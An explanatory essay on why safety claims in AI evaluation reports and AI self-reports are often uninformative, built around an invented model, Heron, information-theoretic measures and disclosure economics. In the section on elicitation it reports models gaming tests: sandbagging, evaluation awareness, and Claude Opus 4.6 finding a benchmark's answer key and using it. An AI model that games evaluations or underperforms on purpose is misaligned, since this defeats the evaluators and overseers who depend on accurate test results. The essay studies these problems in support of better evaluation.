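# How informative are safety claims in AI evaluation reports and AI self-reports?

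## What makes a safety claim uninformative?

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system has, or lacks, a property that bears on harm, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or a tendency to deceive its users. AI developers publish such claims when they release a model, mostly based on tests. AI systems also make them about themselves when asked. Governments, customers and researchers use both kinds of claim to judge whether a system is safe enough to release, buy or leave unsupervised. Few of these readers can repeat the tests, so they rely heavily on the information in the claims themselves, and a claim can be true without being informative.

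### Three statements about one model

Suppose a developer is about to release a language model called Heron. (Heron is invented, and so are its numbers.) The developer's staff put Heron through 500 scenarios that give a model some reason to deceive its user, and they see no deception in any of them. Their published report could then contain any of these sentences:

- Heron is aligned or it is not.
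- Heron is safe, or our tests missed something.
- The risk from Heron is low.

"Heron is aligned or it is not" is true whatever "aligned" means (roughly, that a system tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions). Logic alone guarantees it, just as it guarantees "Heron is purple or it is not." Logicians call such a sentence a tautology. A reader cannot use it to tell Heron from any other model, because it is true of every model, including ones that nobody has built. No developer would publish such an obvious tautology, but longer sentences can have the same form, such as "Heron may or may not behave differently after release."

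The claim "Heron is safe, or our tests missed something" is different, because it would be false if Heron were dangerous and the tests had caught the danger. But anyone who has read that the 500 scenarios turned up nothing has already ruled that case out. For that reader, the claim is a trivially true disjunction, meaning an "either ... or" statement whose options cover every case the reader already thought possible. It doesn't help them decide whether Heron is safe or is dangerous and passed anyway. Someone who had heard nothing about the results would at least learn that the tests had not caught a real danger.

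That sentence omits the tests' sensitivity, the probability that they would detect deception if Heron were prone to it. Without some idea of the sensitivity, a reader cannot judge how likely each of the two remaining cases is, or decide how much further testing to ask for. No one can hold the developer to the sentence later either, because its second half keeps it true even if Heron goes on to deceive its users.

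The claim "the risk from Heron is low" tells readers little because it is vague. Neither logic nor shared background knowledge makes it true, and it seems to exclude something, but nobody can say what. "Low" could mean one chance in a hundred of a serious accident this year, or one in a million. It could also mean low compared with the previous model, or with what a search engine already offers. The claim carries some information, since a developer who honestly expected disaster would be unlikely to write it. But two careful readers can come away with very different figures, and neither can compare Heron with a rival model whose developer also wrote "low". Nor can they name an event that would prove the claim wrong, because after an accident the developer can point out that "low" never meant zero.

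In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) include "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation" among their examples of the main kinds of claim that developers of the most capable models make. They argue that a reader would need to know the evaluation's scope and method, the raters' qualifications and the scoring criteria to assess this claim, but would typically find the method vague and the testers all in-house.

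The only fix for a tautology is to delete it. The disjunction needs a statement of the test's sensitivity. For example, if Heron deceived its user in one such scenario in a hundred, 500 independent scenarios would have shown at least one deception with over 99 percent probability, provided that Heron behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. "Low" needs an event, a period and a number, such as a chance below one in a thousand that Heron contributes to a specified kind of accident within a year. Measures of information can quantify how much each fix adds.

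### Informative, true, supported, reassuring

A claim is informative if it would change a reasonable reader's probabilities about the safety question at hand, and it need not be true to do so. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data and testing of diesel cars that have since been recalled. A specific claim such as an emissions figure can mislead badly, but another party with the right instruments can disprove a false one, whereas no test could disprove "Heron is aligned or it is not".

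How informative a claim is doesn't depend on how well it is supported, since the tautology can be proved and many informative claims have little support. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that even experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65 percent of the time. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have made the more interesting claim that their models are capable of graduate-level scientific reasoning, which the test largely fails to support. Stein-Perlman (2025) makes a similar criticism of safety claims in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Companies conclude that their models' capabilities are not too dangerous, he argues, but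 usually don't explain why the results, which often look strong, indicate that. Such a conclusion can be definite even when the argument for it is missing.

Making a safety claim easier to support can make it less informative. A developer accused of overclaiming can always respond by claiming less, which is often the right response. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues want researchers who cannot share their evidence even in confidence to limit their claims to what that evidence can support. But a developer who keeps cutting will end up with "Heron is safe, or our tests missed something". A reviewer who checks only whether the evidence supports the claim will always accept that sentence, even though readers learn almost nothing from it about Heron's safety.

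How reassuring a claim is doesn't show how informative it is. If Heron's developer reported that the model had given usable instructions for an attack in three of twenty attempts, readers would be alarmed, but they would learn much more than from a reassuring claim like "the risk is low," which gives them little information.

### Evaluation reports, thresholds and elicitation

In an evaluation report, a developer or outside tester publishes an account of the safety tests it ran on a model. Developers call theirs system cards or model cards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give two reasons for publishing them: the results are evidence for the developer's safety claims, and outsiders can examine the methods. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also publish test results.

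Many claims in these reports concern thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, reports that twelve companies published or updated documents setting out such commitments in 2025. In the same year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. A rule-out claim is a claim that test results do show a model to be below a threshold. It can be more informative than "the risk is low" if the threshold is sharp. If the developer has defined the threshold by a phrase like "meaningful help", the claim is still vague because the policy behind it is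 vague.

Rule-out claims also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, number of attempts and additional training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model that fails a task on one try without tools may manage it on the tenth try with a search engine. As McCaslin and colleagues note, readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the limits of the model or of the elicitation. Stein-Perlman alleges that companies elicit too little and so underestimate their models' capabilities. Kaur (2026), writing from a security vendor's research lab, points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate of harmful answers depends on the model, the testing procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, so testers can change the rate without changing the model. She concludes that safety tests are informative about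 a limited set of propositions, and that evaluators should state which ones.

A test can also miss something because of what the model does. Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming in a test. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI checks for sandbagging as one of the abilities a model would need to evade human control. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which benchmark its questions came from, located the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and argues that when behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use, developers must narrow the claims they draw from the tests. They can do this without settling whether the model is "aware" in any deeper sense. Heron's 500 clean scenarios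 could show only how it behaves in scenarios that look like tests, in which case the 99 percent above would be weak evidence about its behaviour after release.

### Who relies on these claims

Developers use safety claims to justify releasing a model, both to the public and under their own policies. Regulators use them because they rarely have better evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that benchmark performance already helps determine how the Act classifies models by risk. They warn that tests which do not measure what matters for safety could create false confidence in unsafe systems or lead to needless restrictions on safe ones.

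Both uses call for a judgement, which test scores alone do not supply. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues separate descriptive claims, that a model achieves a certain percentage on a benchmark, from normative ones, that it is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. Descriptive claims tend to be precise, but a writer can lose that precision in moving from the percentage to the judgement. Officials and buyers act on the judgement, which is also the part outsiders are least able to check. The researchers call this an "evidential inversion" because elsewhere in machine learning, more consequential claims carry a stronger expectation that others can rerun the work, while for frontier safety claims the reverse is often true. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, since a published set of weapons questions could help an attacker. Whether or not the secrecy is justified, readers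 who cannot see the tests have to rely mostly on the wording of the conclusion.

A self-report, by contrast, is what an AI system says about its own conduct, aims or inner states. For example, somebody might ask Heron how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back, and Heron might answer "never". Developers have a practical reason to ask such questions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) explain in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a released model may meet, and that tests of long tasks with tools are expensive to build, so a model's own account is a tempting substitute. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that if models could reliably report on their internal states, that would be a powerful way to assess their safety.

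Anyone can test Heron's "never" by pushing back a thousand times and counting the exceptions, so the claim is neither a tautology nor vague. It could still be uninformative about Heron if every AI assistant gives the same answer regardless of how it then behaves. Blandfort and Pawar found something close to this. Models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about "capable AI agents in general" did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) accordingly requires a self-report not only to be accurate but also to arise from the process it describes.

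### Other names for the problem

Researchers discuss parts of this question, usually in terms of transparency, validity, vagueness and falsifiability, which refer to different faults. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, reports that the theme "Safety claims must earn evidential authority" appears in about three quarters of both its AI ethics papers and its AI safety papers.

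Transparency concerns what a developer discloses. If Heron's developer published all 500 scenarios, a skilled reader could estimate the tests' sensitivity and ignore the empty sentence, but the sentence itself would still be uninformative. Validity concerns the fit between claim and evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues reduce it to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. A trivially true disjunction matches any test, so it can pass this check and still be uninformative. Removing vague words like "low" would not fix the disjunction either, because it would be trivially true even if its terms were exact.

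Falsifiability comes closest to explaining why a claim like "Heron is safe, or our tests missed something" is uninformative, because once the tests have come back clean, nothing could count against it. Two searches, one of preprints since June 2025 and one of the wider web, found no work devoted to disjunctive safety claims like this one, though such narrow searches could easily have missed some. The closest thing in current practice is an item in the STREAM checklist that asks developers to state which results would have overturned their conclusions and whether they recorded those results in advance. Reed and colleagues compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist and found that none of the three had specified such results concretely.

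## How much information does a disjunction carry?

In the 1940s, Claude Shannon showed how to measure the information in a signal, but he treated the signal's meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) proposes a measure for the meaning, based on the idea that a sentence conveys information by ruling things out. A disjunction, such as "Heron is safe, or our tests missed something", usually rules out very little.

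### Counting what a sentence excludes

Their running example is a census of a village with three inhabitants, which records only whether each one is male or female and young or old. The census has 64 possible results. The sentence "a is a young man and b is a young woman" fits four of them and excludes the other 60, and those exclusions make up its content.

To get a number from this, give every possibility a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and write P(s) for the total probability of the possibilities in which a sentence s is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define two measures:

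cont(s) = 1 − P(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ P(s)

The first is the probability that the sentence excludes. The second is in bits, where one bit is what people learn from the answer to a yes/no question if they had thought both answers equally likely. Each halving of P(s) adds one bit.

Let p be "Heron is safe" and q be "the tests are blind", meaning that they would miss a danger if there were one. Suppose a reader thinks all four combinations of p and q are equally likely.

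| Sentence | Possibilities left open | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| p or not p | 4 | 0 | 0 bits |
| p or q | 3 | 0.25 | 0.415 bits |
| p | 2 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| p and q | 1 | 0.75 | 2 bits |

"p or q" is a slightly simplified version of the sentence about Heron. Suppose also that the tests never raise a false alarm and always detect a danger unless they are blind. Then the results are clean in exactly the three cases where "p or q" is true. For readers who already know something, Carnap and Bar-Hillel have a relative measure, which replaces P(s) with the probability of the sentence given what the reader knows. That probability is 1 for a reader who has seen the clean results, so the sentence carries 0 bits for them, compared with the full 0.415 bits for someone who hasn't heard the results.

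The two measures, cont and inf, treat a series of claims differently. If a developer reports several independent yes/no facts, each as likely as not, the first adds 0.5 to cont, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, although there seems to be no reason why the third should be less informative than the first. Each fact adds a full bit to inf. But the cont of two sentences together can never exceed the sum of their separate values, which also seems right, and inf can break this rule. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people have at least two notions of "amount of information" in mind and that no single measure could satisfy all their intuitions.

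They defend the odd behaviour of inf with an example in which two sentences each leave open 32 of 64 equally likely possibilities, but have only one of those in common. Each sentence carries 1 bit, and together they carry 6, because they identify a single possibility. The same thing happens with Heron on a smaller scale. "Heron is safe, or the tests are blind" carries 0.415 bits and "the tests are not blind" carries 1, but together they imply that Heron is safe and carry 2. So the disjunction can be useful as a premise if the developer supplies the other premise, which is why adding the tests' sensitivity repairs it.

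### The pull towards weak claims

Anyone who knows p can truthfully assert "p or q". If Heron's developer knows that Heron is safe and publishes only the disjunction, readers get 0.415 bits instead of 1, a loss of 0.585 bits. By the other measure, they lose half of the content. A developer who knows that both p and q are true and publishes only the disjunction withholds 1.585 of 2 bits.

Each further "or" reduces the information a statement carries. Carnap and Bar-Hillel tabulate the information in disjunctions of independent statements that are each 50% likely to be true. Three such statements joined by "or" carry 0.19 bits, five carry 0.046 and ten carry 0.0014. A developer who adds enough exceptions to "Heron is safe" (unless the tests missed something, users find a new attack, or a later update changes its behaviour) can end up with a statement that is close to a tautology.

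A developer who knows that the tests are blind (q) can assert the disjunction just as truthfully. A reader may be able to infer something from the developer's choice of the weaker sentence, but cont and inf measure only the information in the sentence itself.

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, thought that scientists faced the same choice between saying more and being more likely to be right. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) argued that if scientists aimed for high probability, they should say as little as possible, and ideally only tautologies. They want content instead, which means accepting a lower probability of being right. This trade-off is unavoidable because P(s) = 1 − cont(s). Each extra bit of information halves the prior probability that the sentence is true.

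A developer who only wants to avoid publishing a false safety claim will therefore prefer a tautology or a long disjunction, and can do so honestly. Scoring rules that reward claims for being informative as well as accurate would change this incentive.

Popper also held that a theory's informative content rises in direct proportion to its testability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Scientific laws rule things out. The conservation of energy, for instance, rules out perpetual motion machines, so a statement that one exists at a given place and time would contradict it. "Heron never deceives a user" has the same form, so one logged case of deception would contradict it. But nothing anyone could log would contradict "Heron may sometimes deceive users."

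As Popper accepted, a single counter-instance rarely refutes a claim in practice, because the observation itself can be wrong. Heron's developer could reply that the logged falsehood was a mistake and not a deception. Even a claim with plenty of content can be defended against almost any evidence if nobody has agreed beforehand what would count against it.

Popper wanted theories that were not only improbable in advance but also close to the truth, and he tried to define that closeness by comparing theories' true and false consequences. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that his definitions could not rank any false theory as closer to the truth than another. Content alone is fairly easy to measure, but a measure that combines it with truth is much harder to construct, as a later dispute over contradictions also shows.

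### The trouble with contradictions

If a sentence's content is what it excludes, a contradiction has the most content, because it excludes everything. Its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, pointing out that semantic information in their sense need not be true. They described a self-contradictory sentence as "too informative to be true".

In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi takes the result as a sign that the theory is fundamentally flawed. He argues that information has to be true, and that "false information" is no more information than a false policeman is a policeman. He replaces the sentence's probability with its distance θ from the actual state of affairs, and defines its informativeness as 1 − θ². An exact and true description has distance 0. Any other true sentence has a distance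 equal to the share of all possibilities that it fits, so a tautology, which fits all of them, has distance 1. Falsehoods have negative distances, down to −1 for a contradiction. Tautologies and contradictions therefore both have an informativeness of 0.

Suppose that Heron is safe and its tests are not blind. "Heron is safe" fits two of the four possibilities, so Floridi's formula gives it a distance of 0.5 and a score of 0.75. "Heron is safe, or the tests are blind" fits three and scores 0.44. Floridi's formula ranks the two claims in the same order as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's, but it no longer ranks the contradiction as the most informative.

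But calculating these scores requires knowing which possibility is the actual one. Floridi acknowledges this, calling the setting one of "localised omniscience". Someone reading Heron's evaluation report doesn't yet know whether Heron is safe, so they can't tell whether "Heron is safe" scores 0.75 or isn't information at all. Floridi's measure could help an investigator assess a developer's claims once the facts are known, but it can't help anyone who has to judge those claims on the day of release.

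A second problem with requiring information to be true is that false statements also change people's minds, sometimes for the better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The false statement that 201 are coming is more informative than the true statement that between 100 and 200 are. Floridi can allow for this because he distinguishes being informative from being information, but the word "information" then excludes much of what readers respond to. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, reject the requirement for a related reason: if information is to help explain human thinking, it can't always have to be true. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that Floridi's theory does not even remove the paradox.

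For safety claims, a simpler repair is for readers to check a report for consistency first and apply cont or inf only to sentences that they consider possible. Floridi mentions that the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey likewise excluded inconsistent cases in advance. Nothing useful is lost, because nobody can act on a report that both affirms and denies that Heron can help with a weapon. The check is also useful in practice, since a long report can easily contradict in an appendix what it claims in its summary.

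### Surprising but irrelevant

A more serious fault of inf, for anyone interested in safety, is that it doesn't depend on what a sentence is about. Suppose a reader learns from Heron's report that exactly 217 of the 500 deception scenarios took place in hospitals. If they had thought every number from 0 to 500 equally likely, they gain almost 9 bits, over twenty times as much as from the disjunction, but learn nothing about whether Heron deceives people.

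Mutual information corrects for this. Let S be the safety question, with possible answers s, and let C be the claim that the developer makes, which could be any of several claims c. Then

I(C; S) = Σ P(c, s) log₂ [ P(c, s) / (P(c) P(s)) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of claim and answer. P(c, s) is the probability that the developer makes claim c and the answer is s. If the two are independent, the fraction equals 1 for every pair, its logarithm is 0, and so is the whole sum. The same quantity is the reader's uncertainty about S before the claim, minus the uncertainty that they can expect to have afterwards. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s).

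Carnap and Bar-Hillel already had this measure, which they called the "amount of specification", and they illustrated it with an intelligence test. Somebody wants to know whether a man named Jones is bright, average or dull, and gives these answers probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which makes 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Half of all people at each level of intelligence score between 60 and 80 percent on the test. If Jones does too, the result carries 1 bit by inf, since it had a probability of 1/2, but the probabilities of bright, average and dull don't change. A higher score would rule out dull and a lower one would rule out bright. Averaged over the possible scores, the test yields 0.25 bits, compared with 1.5 bits from learning Jones's intelligence directly, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel call it a pretty poor test.

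The same calculation works for Heron and its four equally likely possibilities. The reader starts with a probability of one half that Heron is safe. An alarm would prove that it is dangerous and remove the full bit of uncertainty. A clean result raises the probability of safety only to two thirds, which removes 0.08 bits. An alarm has a probability of one quarter, so the tests remove 0.31 bits on average, most of which comes from the possibility of an alarm. After a clean result, the statement "Heron is safe, or the tests are blind" adds no information about whether Heron is safe.

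A yes/no question has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so a 200-page report can't provide more than 1 bit about whether Heron is dangerous, however much information it contains about other things. The limit is lower for a reader who already leans toward one answer. Someone who starts out 95 percent sure that Heron is safe can gain at most 0.29 bits on average.

Mutual information also depends on what the developer would have published if the facts had been different, which nobody can tell from a single sentence. If developers write "the risk is low" about safe and dangerous models alike, the phrase has zero mutual information with safety, whatever "low" means. An AI assistant's "never" also has zero mutual information with safety if every assistant gives that answer. To estimate mutual information, a reader needs a record of past claims and how they turned out, or at least a good idea of the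 developer's habits.

### When information changes a decision

Suppose that somebody has to decide whether to release Heron. Release gains 10 units of value if Heron is safe and costs 100 if it is dangerous, while holding Heron back gains and costs nothing. If d is the probability that Heron is dangerous, the expected value of releasing it is

10(1 − d) − 100d = 10 − 110d

This is positive when d is below 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. The decision-maker currently puts d at 5 percent, which gives release an expected value of 4.5, so they release Heron.

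A report that raises d to 8 percent gives the decision-maker information relevant to safety. The expected value of release falls to 1.2, which is still above zero, so they release Heron, as they would have without the report. If the report instead raises d to 12 percent, the expected value of release is −3.2, and they keep Heron in the laboratory. By their new estimate, the report has saved 3.2 units.

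Both reports leave the decision-maker less certain than before, because 8 and 12 percent are closer to even odds than 5 percent is. Carnap and Bar-Hillel noticed that a single result can increase uncertainty, although uncertainty never increases on average over all possible results. Statisticians use relative entropy to score how far a single report moved the probabilities. It is the average of log₂(new probability / old probability), weighted by the new probabilities. The move to 8 percent scores 0.012 bits and the move to 12 percent scores 0.054. A reader can't tell from these scores that only the second move crossed the break-even point.

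Before anyone has read a report, its value is the average improvement that it can be expected to make to the decision. At 5 percent, someone who could find out for certain whether Heron is dangerous would gain 5 units on average, because they would avoid a loss of 100 in one case out of twenty. No test or report about this one decision can be worth more than that. Floridi mentions a standard axiom of decision theory, that in an ideal context and other things being equal, the more informative a message is to someone, the more that person should be willing to pay to find out whether it is true. If "more informative" means more bits, the axiom can easily fail:

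- One planned report will move d to 9 percent or to 1 percent, with equal probability. It has 0.028 bits of mutual information with the safety question. Both figures are below the break-even point, so Heron goes out either way and the report is worth nothing.
- Another has one chance in ten of moving d to 12 percent, and will otherwise lower it to about 4.2 percent. It has only 0.006 bits, less than a quarter as many. But one time in ten it prevents a release with an expected value of −3.2, so it is worth 0.32 units.

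These values depend on the stakes. If a dangerous Heron would cause a loss of 50 instead of 100, the break-even point rises to about 17 percent, and a report that moved d to 12 percent wouldn't change the decision. If the loss would be 1,000, the break-even point is about 1 percent. The decision-maker is then already holding Heron back, because d is 5 percent, and only a very reassuring report could change the decision. A regulator who counts harm to the public and a developer who counts mainly its own losses could therefore agree on every probability in a report and rightly disagree about whether it was worth reading. A trivially true disjunction has no value to either of them, because it doesn't change d.

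### Which measure, and whose probabilities

An editor working on a draft report needs only cont or inf, calculated for each sentence relative to the results readers will already have seen. A sentence that scores zero adds nothing to those results. Mutual information is the better guide for choosing between two tests, or two ways of reporting a test, because it averages over results that nobody has yet and ignores irrelevant detail. Anyone deciding whether to release, buy or restrict a model should care most about decision value, the only one of these measures that depends on the stakes. It is the hardest to pass on to others because it requires a figure for how bad an accident would be, and people disagree about that even more than about probabilities.

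All of these numbers depend on someone's prior beliefs. Treating the four possibilities as equally likely kept the arithmetic simple, but few readers would think a test as likely to be blind as not, or a new model as likely to be dangerous as safe. Take a reader who is 95 percent sure that Heron is safe and who thinks, independently of that, that the tests have an even chance of being blind. For this reader, "Heron is safe" carries 0.07 bits and "Heron is safe, or the tests are blind" carries 0.04, so the developer gives up very little information by hedging. "Heron is dangerous" would carry 4.3 bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel illustrate this dependence on prior beliefs with the weather. Calling a day temperate is informative to a New Yorker, but much less so after that person moves to San Francisco, where most days are temperate.

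Their theory also assumes an ideal reader who instantly sees everything that follows from what they know. Such a reader gets no information from "17 × 19 = 323". Real readers are slower, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel allow that some people may learn quite a lot, in a psychological sense, from a logical truth. This is the best defence of "Heron is safe, or our tests missed something". The sentence adds nothing to the clean results, but a hurried official who had taken them as proof of safety might think again on reading it. A plainer warning would serve that purpose better.

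Whether a report changes a reader's decision also depends on the reader's prior. The evidence that moved the decision-maker from 5 to 12 percent must have been about 2.6 times as likely to appear if Heron was dangerous as if it was safe. A reader who started at 1 percent would move to about 2.6 percent on the same evidence and would still release Heron. One who started at 20 percent would move to about 39 percent, but would not have released it even before seeing the evidence. With the original stakes, the evidence would change the release decision only for readers who started between roughly 3.7 and 9.1 percent.

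A developer can't know each reader's prior, but it can publish its best estimate of that ratio by stating how probable its test results would have been if Heron were dangerous and how probable if it were safe. Readers can then combine the two probabilities with their own priors and stakes, which they can't do with "the risk is low".

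## Can a trivially true statement inform through the decision to make it?

If Heron's developer could have written "Heron is safe" but wrote "Heron is safe, or our tests missed something", readers can learn from that choice even if they learn nothing from the sentence. Measures of the sentence's content don't capture this information. To interpret the choice, readers need some idea of why the developer preferred the weaker sentence and how often it would have done so in other circumstances.

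### What a weak sentence implies

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how such inferences work in *Logic and Conversation*, a 1967 lecture published in 1975. Grice assumed that people in a conversation cooperate and expect each other to follow several maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires. Under the maxim of quality, they should not say what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for.

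In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." That isn't enough to plan a visit. If the speaker is trying to help, they probably don't know the town, so naming one would break the maxim of quality. The speaker never says they don't know, but the listener can work it out. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature.

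Listeners treat "A or B" the same way. Someone who knew that A was true would normally just say so, since "A" is shorter and more informative. So anyone who says "A or B" seems not to know which is true. A reader of "Heron is safe, or our tests missed something" can therefore conclude that the developer doesn't know that Heron is safe. Even a tautology can have an implicature. Grice thought "War is war" was totally uninformative in its literal meaning, but people who hear it usually understand that they should expect terrible things.

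A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. Grice imagined telling his children during a treasure hunt that the prize was either in the garden or in the attic, and adding that he knew which but wouldn't tell them. Developers can also have reasons to say less than they know. If a cautious lawyer removes the word "safe" from every report that Heron's developer publishes, readers can't infer anything about Heron from the weak sentence, because the lawyer's caution explains it.

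### How strong is the evidence?

Suppose a developer says "we cannot rule out danger" for 90 percent of its dangerous models and 30 percent of its harmless ones. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of three, meaning the developer is three times as likely to make it about a dangerous model as about a harmless one. Suppose also that a reader initially gives the developer's new model a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Out of 100 such models, the developer would give the warning for 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 24 of the 80 harmless ones. Since 18 of the 42 models with a warning are dangerous, the warning raises the reader's probability to about 43 percent.

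The reader also learns something if the developer doesn't give the warning, because only 2 of the remaining 58 models, or about 3 percent, are dangerous.

If the developer says "we cannot rule out danger" about every model, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's probability that a given model is dangerous stays at 20 percent. If the developer gives the warning about 99 percent of dangerous models and 95 percent of harmless ones, the warning raises that probability only to 20.7 percent.

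The statement "we cannot rule out danger" has the same literal meaning in all these cases, and it is nearly always true, because no finite set of tests can exclude every danger. The cases differ in how often the developer gives this warning. In this example, how often it warns about harmless models matters most. If the developer warned about all of its dangerous models instead of 90 percent, a warning would raise the probability of danger to 45 percent instead of 43. If it warned about 10 percent of harmless models instead of 30, a warning would raise the probability to 69 percent. Readers seldom know how often a developer warns about harmless models, since calculating this requires a record of warnings that turned out to be unnecessary.

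### When silence is bad news

Grice's inference depends on the speaker trying to help. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that readers can sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from a purely self-interested speaker. In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

To see why, suppose an auditor has given Heron a safety grade from 0 to 5, where 5 is the safest and all six grades are equally likely. The developer can publish the grade or keep it secret, but can't forge it, and wants Heron to seem as safe as possible. Readers who see no grade might start by assuming the average, 2.5. A developer with a 3, 4 or 5 then does better by publishing. Once readers realise this, they take silence to mean a 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1, so a developer with a 2 publishes too. Silence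 now means a 0 or a 1, and a developer with a 1 publishes to avoid being mistaken for one with a 0. Only a developer with a 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument also covers vague statements. Suppose the developer may publish any range that contains the true grade. Readers who see "between 2 and 5" should assume a 2, because a developer with a 3 could have written "between 3 and 5". If the argument works, they should likewise take "between 0 and 5", which is trivially true, to mean a 0, the worst grade.

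Unravelling needs strong assumptions, though. The developer must know the grade, and readers must know that it does. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that unravelling breaks down when the audience is unsure what the speaker knows. If some developers never test for deception, one that tested and found a lot of it can stay silent, and readers may assume it never tested. Publishing must also have no downside, but the details of a weapons test could help an attacker, so a developer can have a good reason to withhold even favourable results.

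Readers also have to know what the developer wants them to believe. A carmaker gains nothing if people think its brakes might fail, but an AI developer that says its model might be dangerous is also advertising how capable the model is. Finally, readers must follow the reasoning to the end, which people in laboratory experiments often don't do.

### Readers who are not sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game in which a sender had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The more they expected to gain from withholding, the more they withheld, and their expectations about receivers were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated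 feedback.

Vague statements gave senders another way to exploit this. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports an experiment in which each sender had a number from 0 to 5. Senders earned more if the receiver guessed higher, while receivers earned more for guessing accurately. In one version, which followed the design of Jin and colleagues, senders could reveal either the exact number or nothing. In the other, they could state any range that contained the number.

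The researchers expected some receivers to be naive and guess the middle of whatever range they saw. The best strategy for a sender is then to extend the range as high as possible. A college ranked tenth will probably call itself a "top 10 college" for the same reason. If a sender with a 2 says "between 2 and 5", a naive receiver guesses 3.5. A sophisticated receiver guesses 2, so the sender is no worse off. The most common messages in the experiment were very close to this form, and the receivers included both naive and sophisticated players.

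Requiring exact numbers involves a trade-off, because senders with low numbers then say nothing. The table gives the average squared error of receivers' guesses under the researchers' model when half of the receivers are naive.

| Receivers | Any true range allowed | Exact number or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.29 | 1.42 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0.08 |
| All | 1.15 | 0.75 |

Naive receivers gain much more from the rule that senders must be exact than sophisticated receivers lose. In the experiment, naive receivers made smaller mistakes under this rule, while sophisticated receivers did equally well or worse. The overall improvement was not statistically significant across all senders, because a few mistakenly withheld the highest number, but it was significant among the majority who played rationally.

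Senders who are required to disclose the truth can still obscure it. In *Complex Disclosure*, a related experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders had to report their number truthfully but could present it as the sum of a string of numbers. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and profited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. A developer could similarly obscure an unwelcome result by putting it in the appendix of a very long report.

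Regulators and security researchers are probably more suspicious than the average player in a laboratory game. But the players in Deversi and colleagues' experiment saw their earnings after each of 15 rounds, and they became more sophisticated over time. People who read safety claims rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out whether a model that a developer called safe really was.

### Claims that nobody can check

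Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a sender can be vague but can't lie. That assumption is reasonable for a test score if outsiders can repeat the test, but poor for "the risk is low" or "we cannot rule out danger", which are a developer's own judgements. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a sender can make freely and nobody can verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative, but that it is less precise when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict.

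A version of their model applied to Heron shows why. Suppose Heron's safety is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the developer knows the number. Readers want to trust Heron exactly as much as its safety warrants, while the developer wants them to trust it by 0.1 more than that. Exact claims about Heron's safety can't stay credible, because if readers believed them, the developer would claim 0.6 when the number was 0.5, and readers would soon stop believing the claims.

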